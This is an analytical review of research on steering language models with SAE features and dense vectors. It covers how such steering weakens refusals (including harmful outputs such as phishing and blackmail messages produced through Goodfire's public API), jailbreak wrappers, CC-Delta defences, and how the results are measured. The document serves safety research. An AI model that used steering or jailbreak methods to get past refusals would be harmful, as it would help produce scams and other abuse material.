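Korznikov and colleagues report that steering with SAE features raised harmful compliance by 1 to 4 percentage points more than steering with random directions at the same layer and strength. They suggest that this is because SAE features make better use of the structure of activation space. If the result held generally, steering towards a concept would be riskier than adding noise, and the precision that makes SAE features attractive would add to the risk.

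The 4-point gap comes entirely from the bomb request. With 1,000 directions of each kind, it amounts to 40 directions, more than chance would usually produce. But even with this many directions, one request can't show whether the gap holds for others, because compliance rates differ by a factor of more than 100 across categories of request.

The gap between SAE features and random directions also comes mostly from strong steering. At a strength of 0.75, only 1 per cent of the SAE features made the model comply with the bomb request, so their lead over random directions was at most 1 point. At 0.5, it was at most 0.2 points. A lead of 4 points must come from strengths above 0.75, where random steering already lowers the model's accuracy on MMLU.

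Across all 100 requests, SAE features were no more effective than random directions. Both averaged 4.6 per cent compliance on Llama. Slightly more random directions than SAE features (387 against 353) made the model comply with at least five requests, but this difference could easily be chance.

This comparison is also flawed, because the random directions were applied at layer 16 and the SAE features at layer 19. Random steering of Llama was most effective at layer 16, so random directions at layer 19 would probably have scored below 4.6 per cent, which would make SAE features look worse than random ones. It is hard to guess how much lower the score would have been, since layer 19 is only a little past the middle of the model. Running the 1,000 random directions on all 100 requests at layer 19 would settle this with little extra work, because the SAE features have already been tested there.

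Current evidence suggests that steering with SAE features weakens refusals about as much as steering with random directions. Whether it weakens them somewhat more is still unclear. Even a similar effect is a serious concern for developers, because choosing a feature with a clear, harmless meaning has not been shown to protect refusals any better than choosing a direction at random.

Vectors computed without an SAE also carry this risk. The team steered Llama 3.1 8B with dense vectors for particular languages, computed by subtracting average activations. The rate of harmful answers rose to 12.4 per cent with the Russian vector and 9.9 per cent with the Turkish one, but only to 2.4 per cent with French and 0.9 per cent with Arabic. The order of the languages may be specific to this model. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports a larger effect from steering a Qwen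 model towards "self-awareness", which raised attack success from 4 to 42 per cent.

### What changed between the two versions

Much higher figures than these also circulate. They come from the first version of the paper, which Korznikov and colleagues published in September 2025 and revised heavily in February 2026.

| Result | September 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance under random steering, range in the abstract | 2–27% | 1–13% |
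| Random directions, Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 3.8% |
| SAE features, Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 4.6% |
| SAE features that broke at least five requests | 668 of 1,000 | 353 of 1,000 |
| Random directions that broke at least five requests on Llama | 830 of 1,000 | 387 of 1,000 |
| Most requests that a single SAE feature broke | 49 of 100 | 35 of 100 |

Part of the drop comes from weaker steering. The first version's count of 830 random directions came from steering at a strength of 2, a third of the way through the network. In the revised version, the team steered at 0.75 in the middle of the network and chose that strength to protect the MMLU score. The lower figures are more relevant to developers, who would not knowingly release a model that steering had visibly damaged. They also answer an objection to the first version, that steering strong enough to impair the model in general would naturally impair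 its refusals too.

In the first version, random steering made the Llama model with 70 billion parameters give harmful answers to about a quarter of the requests, a result that the later tests on smaller models cannot replace. A larger model is therefore not necessarily harder to disturb, although this figure too may depend on strong steering.

The 13 per cent at the upper end of the revised range matches Llama's rate for fraud and deception, and Korznikov and colleagues say the range depends on both the model and the prompt. The figure is therefore best read as a rate for the easiest requests, not the average for an especially vulnerable model.

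Korznikov and colleagues also changed their claim about SAE features. In the first version, they concluded that these features get past a model's safeguards more effectively than random noise. The revised abstract, which also appears in the programme of the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, describes the two as having comparable potential for harm. The revised paper still lists the features' lead of 1 to 4 points among its key findings, so readers can find support in it for either position.

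The revised paper also gives inconsistent counts of the features that made the model comply with at least five harmful requests, with 353 in the text and 668 in the caption of the corresponding figure. The first version also gave 668, so the caption was almost certainly not updated. Another caption gives the overall rate on Llama as 4.5 to 5.6 per cent, while the text gives 4.6 per cent for both kinds of steering. This discrepancy has no equally obvious explanation, but it is too small to affect the conclusions.

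### Harmless labels and a public steering service

A developer could not tell from Goodfire's short feature labels that the most potent features were risky. The feature that made the model comply with 35 harmful requests has a label about modal verbs that express possibility, such as "might" or "could". Others near the top concern brand identity and offering a list of options. In the first version, brand identity was the most potent feature, followed by physical positioning and technical implementations. Of the labels the team names, only brand identity is on both lists, which suggests that the ranking depends on where and how strongly one steers.

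A harmless label does not guarantee that steering with a feature is safe. The label summarises the kind of text on which the feature is active, but the effect of steering depends on what the feature's direction does to the later layers. For example, a feature that is active on lists of options may also push the model towards writing such a list, and a helpful answer to a harmful request often takes that form. Korznikov and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it would not obviously account for the brand identity feature. They did check whether the features that raised harmful compliance resemble Llama's known refusal direction, and found almost no similarity.

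In one of their examples, steering with a feature for Portuguese made Llama write in Portuguese, as intended, but the model also complied with a harmful request that it had refused before. A developer who tested only whether the language had changed would have considered the steering successful.

The team used Goodfire's public API, which let customers steer Llama 3.1 8B, to test whether the problem occurs outside their own set-up. They steered with the brand identity feature at the API's default strength. The model then gave harmful answers to requests for a scam email, a phishing email and a blackmail message, among others. It sometimes opened with a disclaimer before complying, and sometimes presented the material as fiction or a thought experiment.

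This case shows that the failure can occur at settings a company chose for ordinary customers. We cannot estimate from it how often the failure occurs, because the team picked a feature they already knew to be potent and published only five examples. The default settings are also proprietary, so we cannot tell whether they were stronger or weaker than 0.75 on the main experiment's scale.

Because of the disclaimers, a person who skims the first line, or a program that searches for stock refusal phrases, could mistake a harmful answer for a safe one.

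### Why success on one request predicts little about another

If the same features broke most requests, a developer could find them with a short test and avoid them. Korznikov and colleagues therefore asked how well success on one request predicts success on another. For two requests $A$ and $B$, the quantity of interest is

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{\text{number of features that break both } A \text{ and } B}{\text{number of features that break } A}.$$

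If the share of features breaking $A$ that also break $B$ is close to the share of all features that break $B$, then knowing that a feature broke $A$ doesn't help predict whether it breaks $B$. The team averaged the first share over requests from the three categories that SAE features broke most easily and the three they broke least easily. The averages were low throughout and often barely above the share of all features that break requests in the second category, even when both requests came from the same category. The only pattern they saw was that features that broke a request in a difficult category were slightly more likely to break one in an easy category.

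Random directions behaved much the same way in the tests on Llama and Qwen, so the poor prediction is not specific to Goodfire's SAE.

The estimates for the most resistant categories are rough. Testing 1,000 directions on ten requests per category gives 10,000 answers in each, so a rate of 0.1 per cent means about ten harmful answers. If the rates for SAE features were similar, any probability conditional on a success in such a category would be based on only a few features.

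Korznikov and colleagues conclude that screening features for safety is practically infeasible, because each feature would have to be tested against an enormous and growing set of harmful requests. This seems right if the aim is to certify a feature as safe. Suppose steering with a feature makes the model comply with 1 per cent of harmful requests of the kind in JailbreakBench. A test on 100 such requests would miss this about 37 per cent of the time. Even the 183 features that produced no harmful compliance in the test could have true rates of up to about 3 per cent, by the statistical rule of three. For a service with many users, 3 per cent of harmful requests could be a large number. The rate might be higher for kinds of requests that the benchmark does not contain.

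Screening can still identify some features that a developer should avoid, such as the one that broke 35 of 100 requests, because the features differ more than chance would explain. A feature that breaks 5 per cent of requests would pass a test on 20 requests about 36 per cent of the time, but a test on 100 less than 1 per cent of the time. Screening is practical for a developer who plans to use a few features, since the benchmark has to be run only once for each feature at the intended layer and strength. It is much harder for a service that lets customers choose among thousands of features and set the strength themselves, particularly if they can combine features, because testing each feature alone does not show that a combination is safe.

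The difficulty of predicting a vector's effect on one request from its effect on another also offers little protection against someone who means to do harm. On most of the models they tested, Korznikov and colleagues found that deliberately combined vectors could break refusals on far more requests than single random directions did.

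## What steering does to instruction-following and conversation

MMLU, which Korznikov and colleagues used to set their steering strength, mainly tests knowledge. People who use a chat model also need it to write readable text, follow instructions on content and format, and stay useful throughout a conversation. Researchers often report these abilities together as general quality, although steering can damage one without damaging another.

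Experiments with SAE steering have usually measured knowledge with MMLU and fluency with a judge model. For instruction-following, a judge can rate whether an answer fits the request, or a program can check whether it obeys explicit constraints, as in IFEval. If the request sets a limit of fewer than 100 words, a good 400-word summary would satisfy most judges but fail the program's check. There is less evidence on conversation, and most of it is indirect.

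### Early tests with single concepts

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the limits of steering found in a social-bias study that Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic published in October 2024. Extreme steering values made the text less coherent, and steering also changed untargeted behaviour in ways that were hard to predict. How well steering worked varied between features and between areas of testing. An engineer could therefore expect good results only within a limited range of strengths, and would probably have to find that range again for each feature.

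In *AxBench* (January 2025), researchers had Gemma 2 models answer everyday instructions while steering them towards an unrelated concept. They used 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in a 2-billion-parameter model and two in a 9-billion-parameter model. For each concept, they chose the steering strength on five instructions and tested it on five others. The judge's instruction score measures only how well the answer relates to the instruction, so an answer on the right topic could get full marks while ignoring a word limit.

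Prompting beat every other method, fine-tuning came second, and SAE features were not competitive. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025) reports overall scores of about 0.2 for SAE steering and 0.9 for prompting, out of 2. Each answer scores either zero or at least 1 overall, so an average of 0.2 means that at least four in five answers got a zero for at least one of concept, relevance and fluency, though the average doesn't show which.

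Louapre wanted to reconcile this result with Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic's public demonstration in May 2024 of a model steered to keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. He steered Llama 3.1 8B with an Eiffel Tower feature at layer 15 and had a judge grade the answers on the three *AxBench* scales. Adding less than 5 times the feature's direction had no visible effect. Between 5 and 10 times, the model began to mention the tower, and its instruction and fluency scores dropped abruptly. Above 10 times, it produced strings such as "E E E E". The best setting was 8.5, about half the typical length of an activation at that layer.

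Even within this range, the right strength depended on the prompt. When asked "Who are you?", the model claimed to be a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and wrote repetitive gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

Korznikov and colleagues found that random steering of the same model at 0.75 times the average activation length barely lowered MMLU accuracy, but in Louapre's experiment the model already wrote gibberish at roughly 0.6. The two experiments used different layers and directions, so the results do not conflict, but a strength that preserves MMLU accuracy may still be too high for coherent writing.

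Louapre then tested the 8.5 setting on 400 instructions. The steered model averaged 1.03 for concept, 1.35 for instruction and 0.78 for fluency, with an overall score of 0.44. Without steering, but with a system prompt ordering it to mention the tower every time, the model scored 1.55 for fluency and 1.67 overall.

The steered model's overall score of 0.44 is surprisingly low, since the harmonic mean of its three averages would be about 1.0. But the judge graded each answer separately, so an average of 0.44 means that at least 56 per cent of the answers scored zero on at least one scale, which the three separate averages don't show.

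In Louapre's tests at different steering strengths, the instruction and fluency scores correlated at 0.80 with each other, and each correlated at −0.90 with the amount of repetition. A low instruction score therefore mostly meant that the model was repeating itself rather than neglecting part of a request it had understood. Fluency improved when he made the model's word choice less random and penalised repeated words. Clamping the feature produced more references to the Eiffel Tower than adding its direction did, without reducing fluency, while steering eight features for the tower together helped only marginally. These results show what happens when steering breaks the text, but they provide little evidence about whether milder steering weakens instruction-following while the text still reads well.

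### Auto Steer and plain prompting

Goodfire's Auto Steer tool chose features automatically from a user's typed request, such as "be funny". It generated examples with and without that behaviour, found features that separated them and calculated a value for each feature.

Sprejer first compared Auto Steer with prompting in *Mind the Coherence Gap*, a forum post based on a week-long project from January 2025. He tested ten requests on 30 open-ended prompts each, using Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Auto Steer lowered coherence by about 0.6 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and it was no better at producing the requested behaviour than adding the request to the end of the prompt. On the larger model, he improved both results by having a Llama model pick three features from a list of ten, so the problem was partly Auto Steer's choice of features.

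Several of the failures Sprejer describes would pass a simple grammar check. Some answers got stuck on words related to the request, such as "ideas" and "creative". Others stayed grammatical but drifted off topic, or took on the requested style without conveying much information. A user would find such answers useless in a conversation. Sprejer warns that the numbers from such a small project are only a rough guide.

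In the larger 2026 study, Sprejer and colleagues tested 14 behaviours on 171 MMLU questions and had the models write out their reasoning before answering. A judge graded behaviour and coherence, each out of 5.

| Model and measure | No steering | Request in prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
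| Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy (%) | 64.1 | 66.2 | 46.3 | 52.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy (%) | 85.5 | 86.9 | 73.4 | 79.0 |

Auto Steer lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 18 points and the larger model's by 12. The loss depended heavily on the behaviour. Steering the smaller model to be concise left its accuracy at 61 per cent, but steering it to be educational and accessible reduced accuracy to 25 per cent, the level of random guessing. Among the cases that Sprejer and colleagues single out for the larger model, steering it to be motivational did the most harm, reducing accuracy to 36 per cent.

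These losses can reflect failures of knowledge, coherent reasoning or formatting. Sprejer and colleagues marked an answer wrong if the model left out the tag that was supposed to introduce it, even if the model knew the right option, and they report that missing tags usually came with incoherent text. Measuring all three together may be why accuracy fell so much further than MMLU scores did in experiments where steering was mild or the model only had to choose a letter.

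Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting offers the best balance between control and quality. However, prompting raised the behaviour score by only 0.20 points on the smaller model and 0.02 on the larger one, which partly explains why it had no side effects. Comparing the methods at equal strength of behaviour would be fairer, but the published averages do not allow this.

They also argue that the steering mechanism, rather than the behaviour it produces, causes the damage. The best support is in the last column of the table. On the smaller model, combining Auto Steer with a request in the prompt made the behaviour stronger than Auto Steer alone, yet accuracy rose from 46 to 53 per cent. If being funny or emotional spoiled the answers, accuracy should have fallen further. The experiment would be difficult to repeat because Goodfire has deprecated its SAE demo interface and API, according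 to a February 2026 update to its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*.

### Jailbreak features and the IFEval score

Assogba and colleagues measured safety, knowledge, fluency and instruction-following separately in the same experiment. Their method, Context-Conditioned Delta Steering (CC-Delta), uses the mean shift described earlier, and its main novelty is how they choose which features to shift.

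They compare feature values only on the tokens of the request itself, which are the same with and without the wrapper. Since information passes only forwards, any difference must come from wrapper text that stands before the request. Features that differ in more than 95 per cent of the pairs are dropped, because such near-universal changes probably reflect the template's style. For every remaining feature $f$, a statistical test (the Wilcoxon signed-rank test) checks whether the median difference is reliably above or below zero, with a correction for testing tens of thousands of features at once. The features that pass are ranked by

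$$R_f = \frac{|\operatorname{median}(d_f)|}{\operatorname{std}(d_f) + \epsilon},$$

where $d_f$ is the set of differences for that feature over all pairs and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A feature that shifts by a moderate amount in most pairs ranks above one that shifts a lot in a few. The experimenter then decides how many features to steer, starting from the top, and how strongly.

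The team applied twelve jailbreaks (six wrappers and six re-writers) to each of 808 harmful requests. They chose features using half of the requests and only five of the wrappers, then tested on the other half with all twelve jailbreaks. The safety score is 100 minus the average StrongREJECT grade in per cent, so an answer that gives an attacker nothing useful counts as safe, whether it is a refusal or gibberish.

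The table gives results for three settings. For the middle setting, Assogba and colleagues picked the safest configuration in which none of the three quality scores fell by more than 10 points. They set no limit on the drop in quality for the strongest setting.

| Model | CC-Delta setting | Safety | IFEval | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 53.9 | 65.7 | 56.8 | 100.0 |
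| | Losses up to 10 points | 63.3 | 56.4 | 55.8 | 100.0 |
| | No limit | 99.6 | 25.5 | 51.8 | 19.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 56.2 | 81.1 | 72.3 | 100.0 |
| | Losses up to 10 points | 70.5 | 71.9 | 69.6 | 99.9 |
| | No limit | 98.9 | 24.3 | 41.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 67.5 | 84.5 | 68.2 | 99.8 |
| | Losses up to 10 points | 74.1 | 77.7 | 67.4 | 95.9 |
| | No limit | 99.3 | 29.4 | 64.4 | 0.0 |
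| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 53.3 | 80.2 | 74.3 | 99.8 |
| | Losses up to 10 points | 70.4 | 72.8 | 73.7 | 92.0 |
| | No limit | 99.2 | 30.0 | 73.4 | 6.1 |

Across the settings they tried, Assogba and colleagues found that IFEval scores fell roughly linearly as safety rose, while MMLU scores barely changed even when safety rose a lot. The strongest setting is poor evidence for a special link between safety and instruction-following, because the models wrote gibberish there, which is harmless but satisfies few instructions. Gibberish can still pass some IFEval checks by accident, such as the check that a response has no commas, so scores of 25 to 30 may be close to the lowest that steering can produce.

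At the middle setting, IFEval fell by about 9 points on the two Gemma models and MMLU fell by 1 to 3, while fluency did not change. Instruction-following therefore declined in text that still read well, which neither *AxBench* nor Louapre's experiment could have shown. However, fluency on harmful requests is not a reliable guide to fluency in ordinary answers. The team tested circuit breakers, a form of fine-tuning meant to disrupt the model's processing of harmful content. On Qwen, this gave a fluency score of 1.9 and an IFEval score of 77, so the model evidently wrote nonsense in reply to harmful requests and normal text elsewhere.

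Some forms of steering sharply reduced MMLU scores. On Gemma 2 9B, the strongest CC-Delta setting lowered MMLU by 31 points. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds a dense vector computed from the same kinds of prompts, reduced both Gemma models to 23 per cent at its strongest setting, slightly below chance. The choice of features also affected the results. On Llama, averaging over all tokens instead of only those of the request sharply lowered MMLU, and also dropping the statistical ranking made both MMLU and fluency collapse. Stable MMLU scores are therefore due to the directions that CC-Delta finds rather than to steering in general.

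Refusals do not seem to explain most of the fall in IFEval scores. Assogba and colleagues ran the steered models on about 16,000 prompts from OR-Bench, which tests over-refusal with safe requests that look unsafe. As safety rose, the share of these requests the models answered fell more slowly than the IFEval score. The models were still attempting ordinary tasks but following fewer of the instructions attached to them. But OR-Bench might count a garbled attempt as an answer, so the comparison is most convincing at mild steering strengths.

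When losses are kept small, steering adds only modest safety against an attacker who adapts. Against PAIR, the unsteered models had safety scores between 17 and 22. CC-Delta raised them to between 25 and 36 when losses of up to 10 points were allowed. Reaching scores of 77 to 93 required allowing losses of up to 50 points. Under the 10-point limit, the dense vector scored only 18 to 24 and did worse than CC-Delta on all four models, so the SAE helped find a better direction.

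CC-Delta usually needed tens or hundreds of features. Assogba and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments gave poor results because they steered only a handful of features and relied on their labels. Using more features does not help by itself, as Louapre's result with eight shows. His features all represented the same concept and may have been redundant, whereas CC-Delta selects features that respond consistently to wrappers. In tests with 13 SAEs for the Gemma models, neither sparsity nor reconstruction error reliably predicted the trade-off between safety and quality.

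### Whether obeying a jailbreak is instruction-following

Assogba and colleagues write that the trend suggests a strong association between jailbreaking and instruction-following, but they do not explain how it would arise. They refer readers to a later part of the paper for further analysis, but that part covers the number of features and the steering multiplier, not the association. The most natural explanation is that a jailbreak wrapper works on a model because the model is good at following instructions.

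1. A wrapper works by giving the model instructions, and the model produces harmful content in the course of obeying them. This fits the wrappers in the test well. One orders the model to play an amoral adviser, another to give a normal answer followed by an uncensored one, and a third to write an encyclopedia article that begins with "Title:".
2. The model handles these instructions with much the same internal machinery as a legitimate instruction about format or length. No experiment by Assogba and colleagues tests this directly.
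3. The CC-Delta shift moves activations from their state inside a wrapper towards their state for the bare request. It therefore weakens the influence of the instructions around a request, and not only the influence of malicious ones.
4. The shift applies to every prompt. IFEval prompts consist of a task with extra instructions attached, so they suffer. An MMLU question contains almost nothing besides the question, so it does not.

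If all four hold, the same change in the model produces both the benefit and the harm, so a defender who uses this kind of steering cannot avoid the harm by choosing the steering strength more carefully. It would also make sense that MMLU is a poor warning sign.

Some of the team's other results count against a broad version of the argument, in which any gain in safety must reduce instruction-following. They tried a self-reminder, a few sentences before the prompt that tell the model to answer responsibly. It raised safety by 6 to 11 points and changed IFEval by no more than 2 points in either direction. A supporter could reply that the reminder is itself an instruction, so it relies on instruction-following instead of reducing it. The argument could then still hold for steering, but not for safety gains in general.

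Latent adversarial training, which fine-tunes a model to behave safely while an adversary disturbs its activations, raised Qwen's safety by 26 points and lowered its IFEval score by less than 4. CC-Delta, with its 10-point limit, produced a smaller safety gain on Qwen and a larger IFEval loss. On Llama, latent adversarial training lowered IFEval by 67 points, so a model can become safer and still follow instructions, but this method does not reliably produce that result. The dense vector lowered Qwen's IFEval score by almost 9 points and raised its safety by only 4, so steering can also damage instruction-following without doing much to prevent jailbreaks.

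The selected features fit the third premise only loosely. On Llama, the 25 highest-ranked features were all weaker inside the wrapper, and only six were active there at all, so the shift mainly restores what the wrapper had suppressed. If CC-Delta worked by weakening obedience, one might instead expect it to turn down features that become active inside a wrapper. The features' labels, which mention free speech law, musicians and health-conscious drinks, don't support the premise either. Features for obeying the wrapper might be active on the wrapper's own tokens, but CC-Delta leaves those tokens out of the comparison.

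Five of the six re-writer attacks rephrase the request to sound persuasive, for example by appealing to evidence or authority, and contain no orders about roles or formats. Steering with features chosen only from wrappers still made the models safer against these attacks, which refusing to obey a wrapper cannot explain. Perhaps the shift makes the harmful content of a request more prominent whatever surrounds it, in which case the loss of instruction-following would be a separate effect.

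The most direct test would be to subtract the shift instead of adding it. This should move the model towards its state inside a wrapper, so if the argument is right, IFEval scores should hold steady or even rise at mild strengths while safety falls. If IFEval scores fall whether the shift is added or subtracted, the cause is more likely to be the size of the shift. Steering in random directions with shifts of the same length would be a second control, because Korznikov and colleagues found that random steering makes models comply with more harmful requests. If it also lowers IFEval scores as much as CC-Delta does, then steering harms instruction-following whether it makes the model safer or less safe.

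Breaking the IFEval score down by type of instruction would also help. If the argument is right, a steered model would still write the requested letter or summary but ignore the word limit. General damage would be more likely to spoil the letter itself. Assogba and colleagues report only the overall score, so the argument's second premise is untested, and for now the argument is only a plausible explanation of the trend at mild steering strengths.

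### Beyond a single answer

IFEval and fluency grades do not measure whether people would want to keep talking to a steered model. AlpacaEval comes closer, since its judge compares whole answers. Bhargav and Zhu's result for feature 35831 is one of the few that combine a preference-style measure with a safety measure, although they tested refusal of prohibited requests, not resistance to jailbreaks. *AxBench* and Louapre took instructions from AlpacaEval but graded the answers on their own scales, so their scores do not measure how often a judge would prefer the steered model.

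All of these tests stop after one answer, as do both Auto Steer studies and the quality tests by Assogba and colleagues. In *Mind the Coherence Gap*, Sprejer lists dialogue over several turns, consistent refusals and resistance to jailbreaks among the things still to test. O'Brien and colleagues ran long conversations with a steered model, but these were Crescendo attacks, and they scored only whether the attacks succeeded.

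A second turn could reveal damage that is not apparent in the first. The model's earlier answer becomes part of the new prompt, so an answer that drifted off topic may pull the next one further away. Steering may also produce contradictions. Louapre describes a model that claims to be the Eiffel Tower and retracts the claim in the next sentence, and he suggests that other features may be counteracting the steering. A judge who sees one such answer might mark it down slightly, but a user who asks a follow-up question can't know which statement the model will stick to. MT-Bench, which uses two-turn questions, could catch some of these failures if experimenters ran it at the same steering strengths as their jailbreak tests.

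## Which effects are unequal and how much of that is measurement

In all the experiments described so far, steering affected some behaviours more than others, but the inequality was not the same in all of them. Researchers use the word "asymmetric" for at least four different claims. Each claim depends partly on how the experimenters scored the answers, what the scores were before steering, and which steering strength they chose.

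### Four kinds of asymmetry

Steering can affect safety while barely changing knowledge scores. Korznikov and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B complied with an average of 4.6 per cent of harmful requests under random steering, at a strength that lowered its MMLU accuracy by less than 1 per cent.

The kind of damage also seems to depend on the purpose of the steering. Strengthening refusal lowers general quality. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped Phi-3 Mini's refusal feature at 12, MMLU accuracy fell from 69 to 36 per cent. Steering towards something unrelated to refusal makes the model less safe. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steering Qwen 14B towards "self-awareness" raised attack success from 4 to 42 per cent, and to 80 per cent when simple attacks were added to the prompt.

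This contrast arises partly because experimenters count different things as side effects. Those who steer toward more refusal can count only a loss of quality, while those who steer toward a language or style can also count a loss of refusals. Steering the philosophy feature in Phi-3 Mini lowered both benchmark accuracy and refusals, so steering features unrelated to refusal can also reduce quality.

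Instruction-following can decline more than knowledge. On Gemma 2 9B, the mean shift that Assogba and colleagues used against jailbreaks lowered the IFEval score by 9 points and the MMLU score by 3.

Finally, amplifying and suppressing a feature do not have equal and opposite effects. For clamping, this is largely because features are rarely active. The SAE for Phi-3 Mini has 32 of its 24,576 features active at a time, so the average feature is active on only 0.13 per cent of tokens. Clamping such a feature to 12 changes the activations on every token, while clamping it to zero changes them only on the few tokens where the feature was active.

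Adding and subtracting the same vector would be a fairer comparison, but the scores may still be able to change more in one direction than the other. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), subtracting a dense vector meant to promote safety cut Qwen2.5-7B's refusals of harmful requests from 94 to 24 per cent. Adding the vector could have raised refusals by at most 6 percentage points.

### The floor under harmful compliance

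The models that Korznikov and colleagues tested complied with no harmful requests before steering, so the results would look the same even if half of the random directions had made refusals firmer.

A toy calculation illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose a model refuses whenever some internal score is above zero, and a harmful request leaves the score at a margin $m$ above zero. Steering in a random direction adds a disturbance to the score, which follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The refusal flips when the disturbance is below $-m$, so

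$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{s}\right), \qquad \Phi(-1.7) \approx 0.045,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If refusal holds by a margin of 1.7 standard deviations, about 4.5 per cent of refusals flip. The disturbance has no tendency to weaken refusal, since it raises the score as often as it lowers it, but the compliance rate still goes from 0 to 4.5 per cent. The closeness to the observed 4.6 per cent is not evidence for the model, because 1.7 is simply the margin that produces this figure.

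The calculation also shows that such rates are sensitive to the size of the disturbance. A disturbance twice as large would flip 20 per cent of refusals, and one half as large would flip only 0.03 per cent. In the toy model, Llama's rates of 13 per cent for fraud and 0.1 per cent for sexual content correspond to margins of about 1.1 and 3.1 standard deviations. A less than threefold difference in how firmly the model refuses could therefore produce a more than hundredfold difference in harmful compliance.

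*Steering Externalities* (2026) also attributes the loss of safety to a shrinking margin. The study used dense vectors computed from harmless data to do things such as make a model more compliant or have it write in JSON. These vectors moved harmful prompts towards the model's representation of harmless ones. This lowers the margin systematically, whereas the toy disturbance only scatters the score.

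Steering a model on requests that it answers harmfully about half the time could show whether steering systematically makes it more likely to answer or only changes its responses at random. Random changes would turn about as many harmful answers into refusals as refusals into harmful answers, so the average rate of harmful answers would barely change, whereas a systematic shift would raise it.

The closest evidence comes from a search for refusal features in Phi-3 Mini, whose refusal rate could have risen or fallen. Three times as many features lowered the rate as raised it, and a floor effect cannot explain that imbalance. However, all the features came from a single refusal, and in some cases the rate may have dropped because the model digressed rather than because it gave dangerous help.

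The floor weakens the inference that safety is more fragile than other abilities, but a developer whose model goes from 0 to 4.6 per cent harmful compliance has a problem whatever the cause.

### Offsetting errors and short answers

MMLU accuracy, in contrast, can rise or fall, so gains can offset losses. Suppose a model answers 680 of 1,000 questions correctly, and steering makes 4.5 per cent of those answers wrong (about 31), the same share as in the toy calculation. If steering also corrects 21 wrong answers, accuracy falls by only 1 point, although at least 52 answers have changed.

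Gains might not be this large. A wrong answer that changes at random has a one in three chance of becoming right, so about 63 of the 320 wrong answers, or 20 per cent, would have to change. Wrong answers would have to be more than four times as likely to change as right ones. This is plausible, because a model's confidence is often low when its answer is wrong, but experimenters cannot confirm it from an accuracy score. They could check by counting every answer that differs from the unsteered model's, as they already do in effect for refusals.

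MMLU scores also look stable partly because of how the steering strengths were chosen. Korznikov and colleagues picked strengths at which MMLU scores stayed stable, so their result shows that a developer can lose safety without seeing MMLU scores fall. Safety may not always degrade first, since a strength chosen to preserve refusals might lower MMLU scores.

The gap between instruction-following and knowledge depends on the form of the tests. A multiple-choice score can depend on one letter, but an IFEval score depends on a whole answer. If steering harmed every ability equally and introduced a serious error at one token in every 1,000, it would spoil 0.1 per cent of one-token answers but 18 per cent of 200-token answers.

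The two scales also have different lower ends. Guessing gives 25 per cent on MMLU, so Gemma 2 9B had about 47 points to lose. It lost 2.7 points, or 6 per cent of that. On IFEval it lost 11 per cent of its score. Measured this way, the IFEval loss is about twice the MMLU loss, rather than more than three times. The rest of the gap could come from answer length, a real weakness in instruction-following, or both.

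### Incoherent answers that count as safe

At high strengths, whether steering seems to affect safety at all can depend on how gibberish is scored. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, for example, the experimenters split their vector into a "sharp" part, which lies along directions of high curvature (roughly, those in which the model's response to a push is far from linear), and a remainder. They subtracted each part from Qwen2.5-7B on 50 harmful requests and had a judge sort the answers into full compliance, partial compliance and refusal.

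Subtracting the sharp part left full compliance at 2 per cent, the same as without steering, but refusals fell from 94 to 58 per cent. The other 40 per cent of answers were incoherent attempts that the judge classed as partial compliance. Korznikov and colleagues count incoherent text as safe, so by their rule this steering would look harmless. A study that counted every failure to refuse would report a rise from 6 to 42 per cent. Subtracting only the remainder produced 66 per cent full compliance, so the same model could also comply while its answers stayed largely coherent.

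Counting gibberish as safe can also create a trade-off between safety and quality where the two have no connection. Suppose steering turns a share $g$ of all answers into gibberish, whatever the request. If $S$ is the original share of safe answers and $I$ the original share of instructions obeyed, the new scores are

$$S' = S + g(1-S), \qquad I' = (1-g)\,I .$$

Eliminating $g$ gives

$$I' = I\,\frac{1-S'}{1-S},$$

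which is a straight line. With $S = 0.6$, $I = 0.8$ and $g = 0.25$, safety rises by 10 points and instruction-following falls by 20. This assumes that gibberish never satisfies an instruction, which is slightly too strict for IFEval.

Gibberish may therefore account for part of the roughly linear trend that Assogba and colleagues found between these two scores. It is a weaker explanation at the milder settings on the Gemma models, where the answers remained fluent. Reporting the shares of refusals, usable harmful answers and incoherent answers separately would remove most of the ambiguity.

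### Harmful requests with and without a jailbreak

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) ask whether a steering method changes only the behaviour it targets, a property they call specificity. They divide it into three parts. General specificity means the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means it keeps closely related behaviour, and robust specificity means it also keeps this related behaviour under jailbreaks or other unusual inputs.

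The main test used steering to reduce over-refusal and checked whether the model still refused requests that really are harmful. It compared five ways of computing a dense vector. SAE steering was left out because earlier comparisons had found it weaker. Each method used 256 training examples and steered one layer at one token position, with a strength chosen so that the model answered more safe requests without answering more harmful ones. The steered models were then tested on harmful requests, both alone and behind 25 different jailbreak prompts.

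The table gives the range of changes across the five methods, in percentage points. Safety is 100 minus the percentage harmfulness score from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content. The first column of changes comes from PHTest, a set of safe requests that look harmful.

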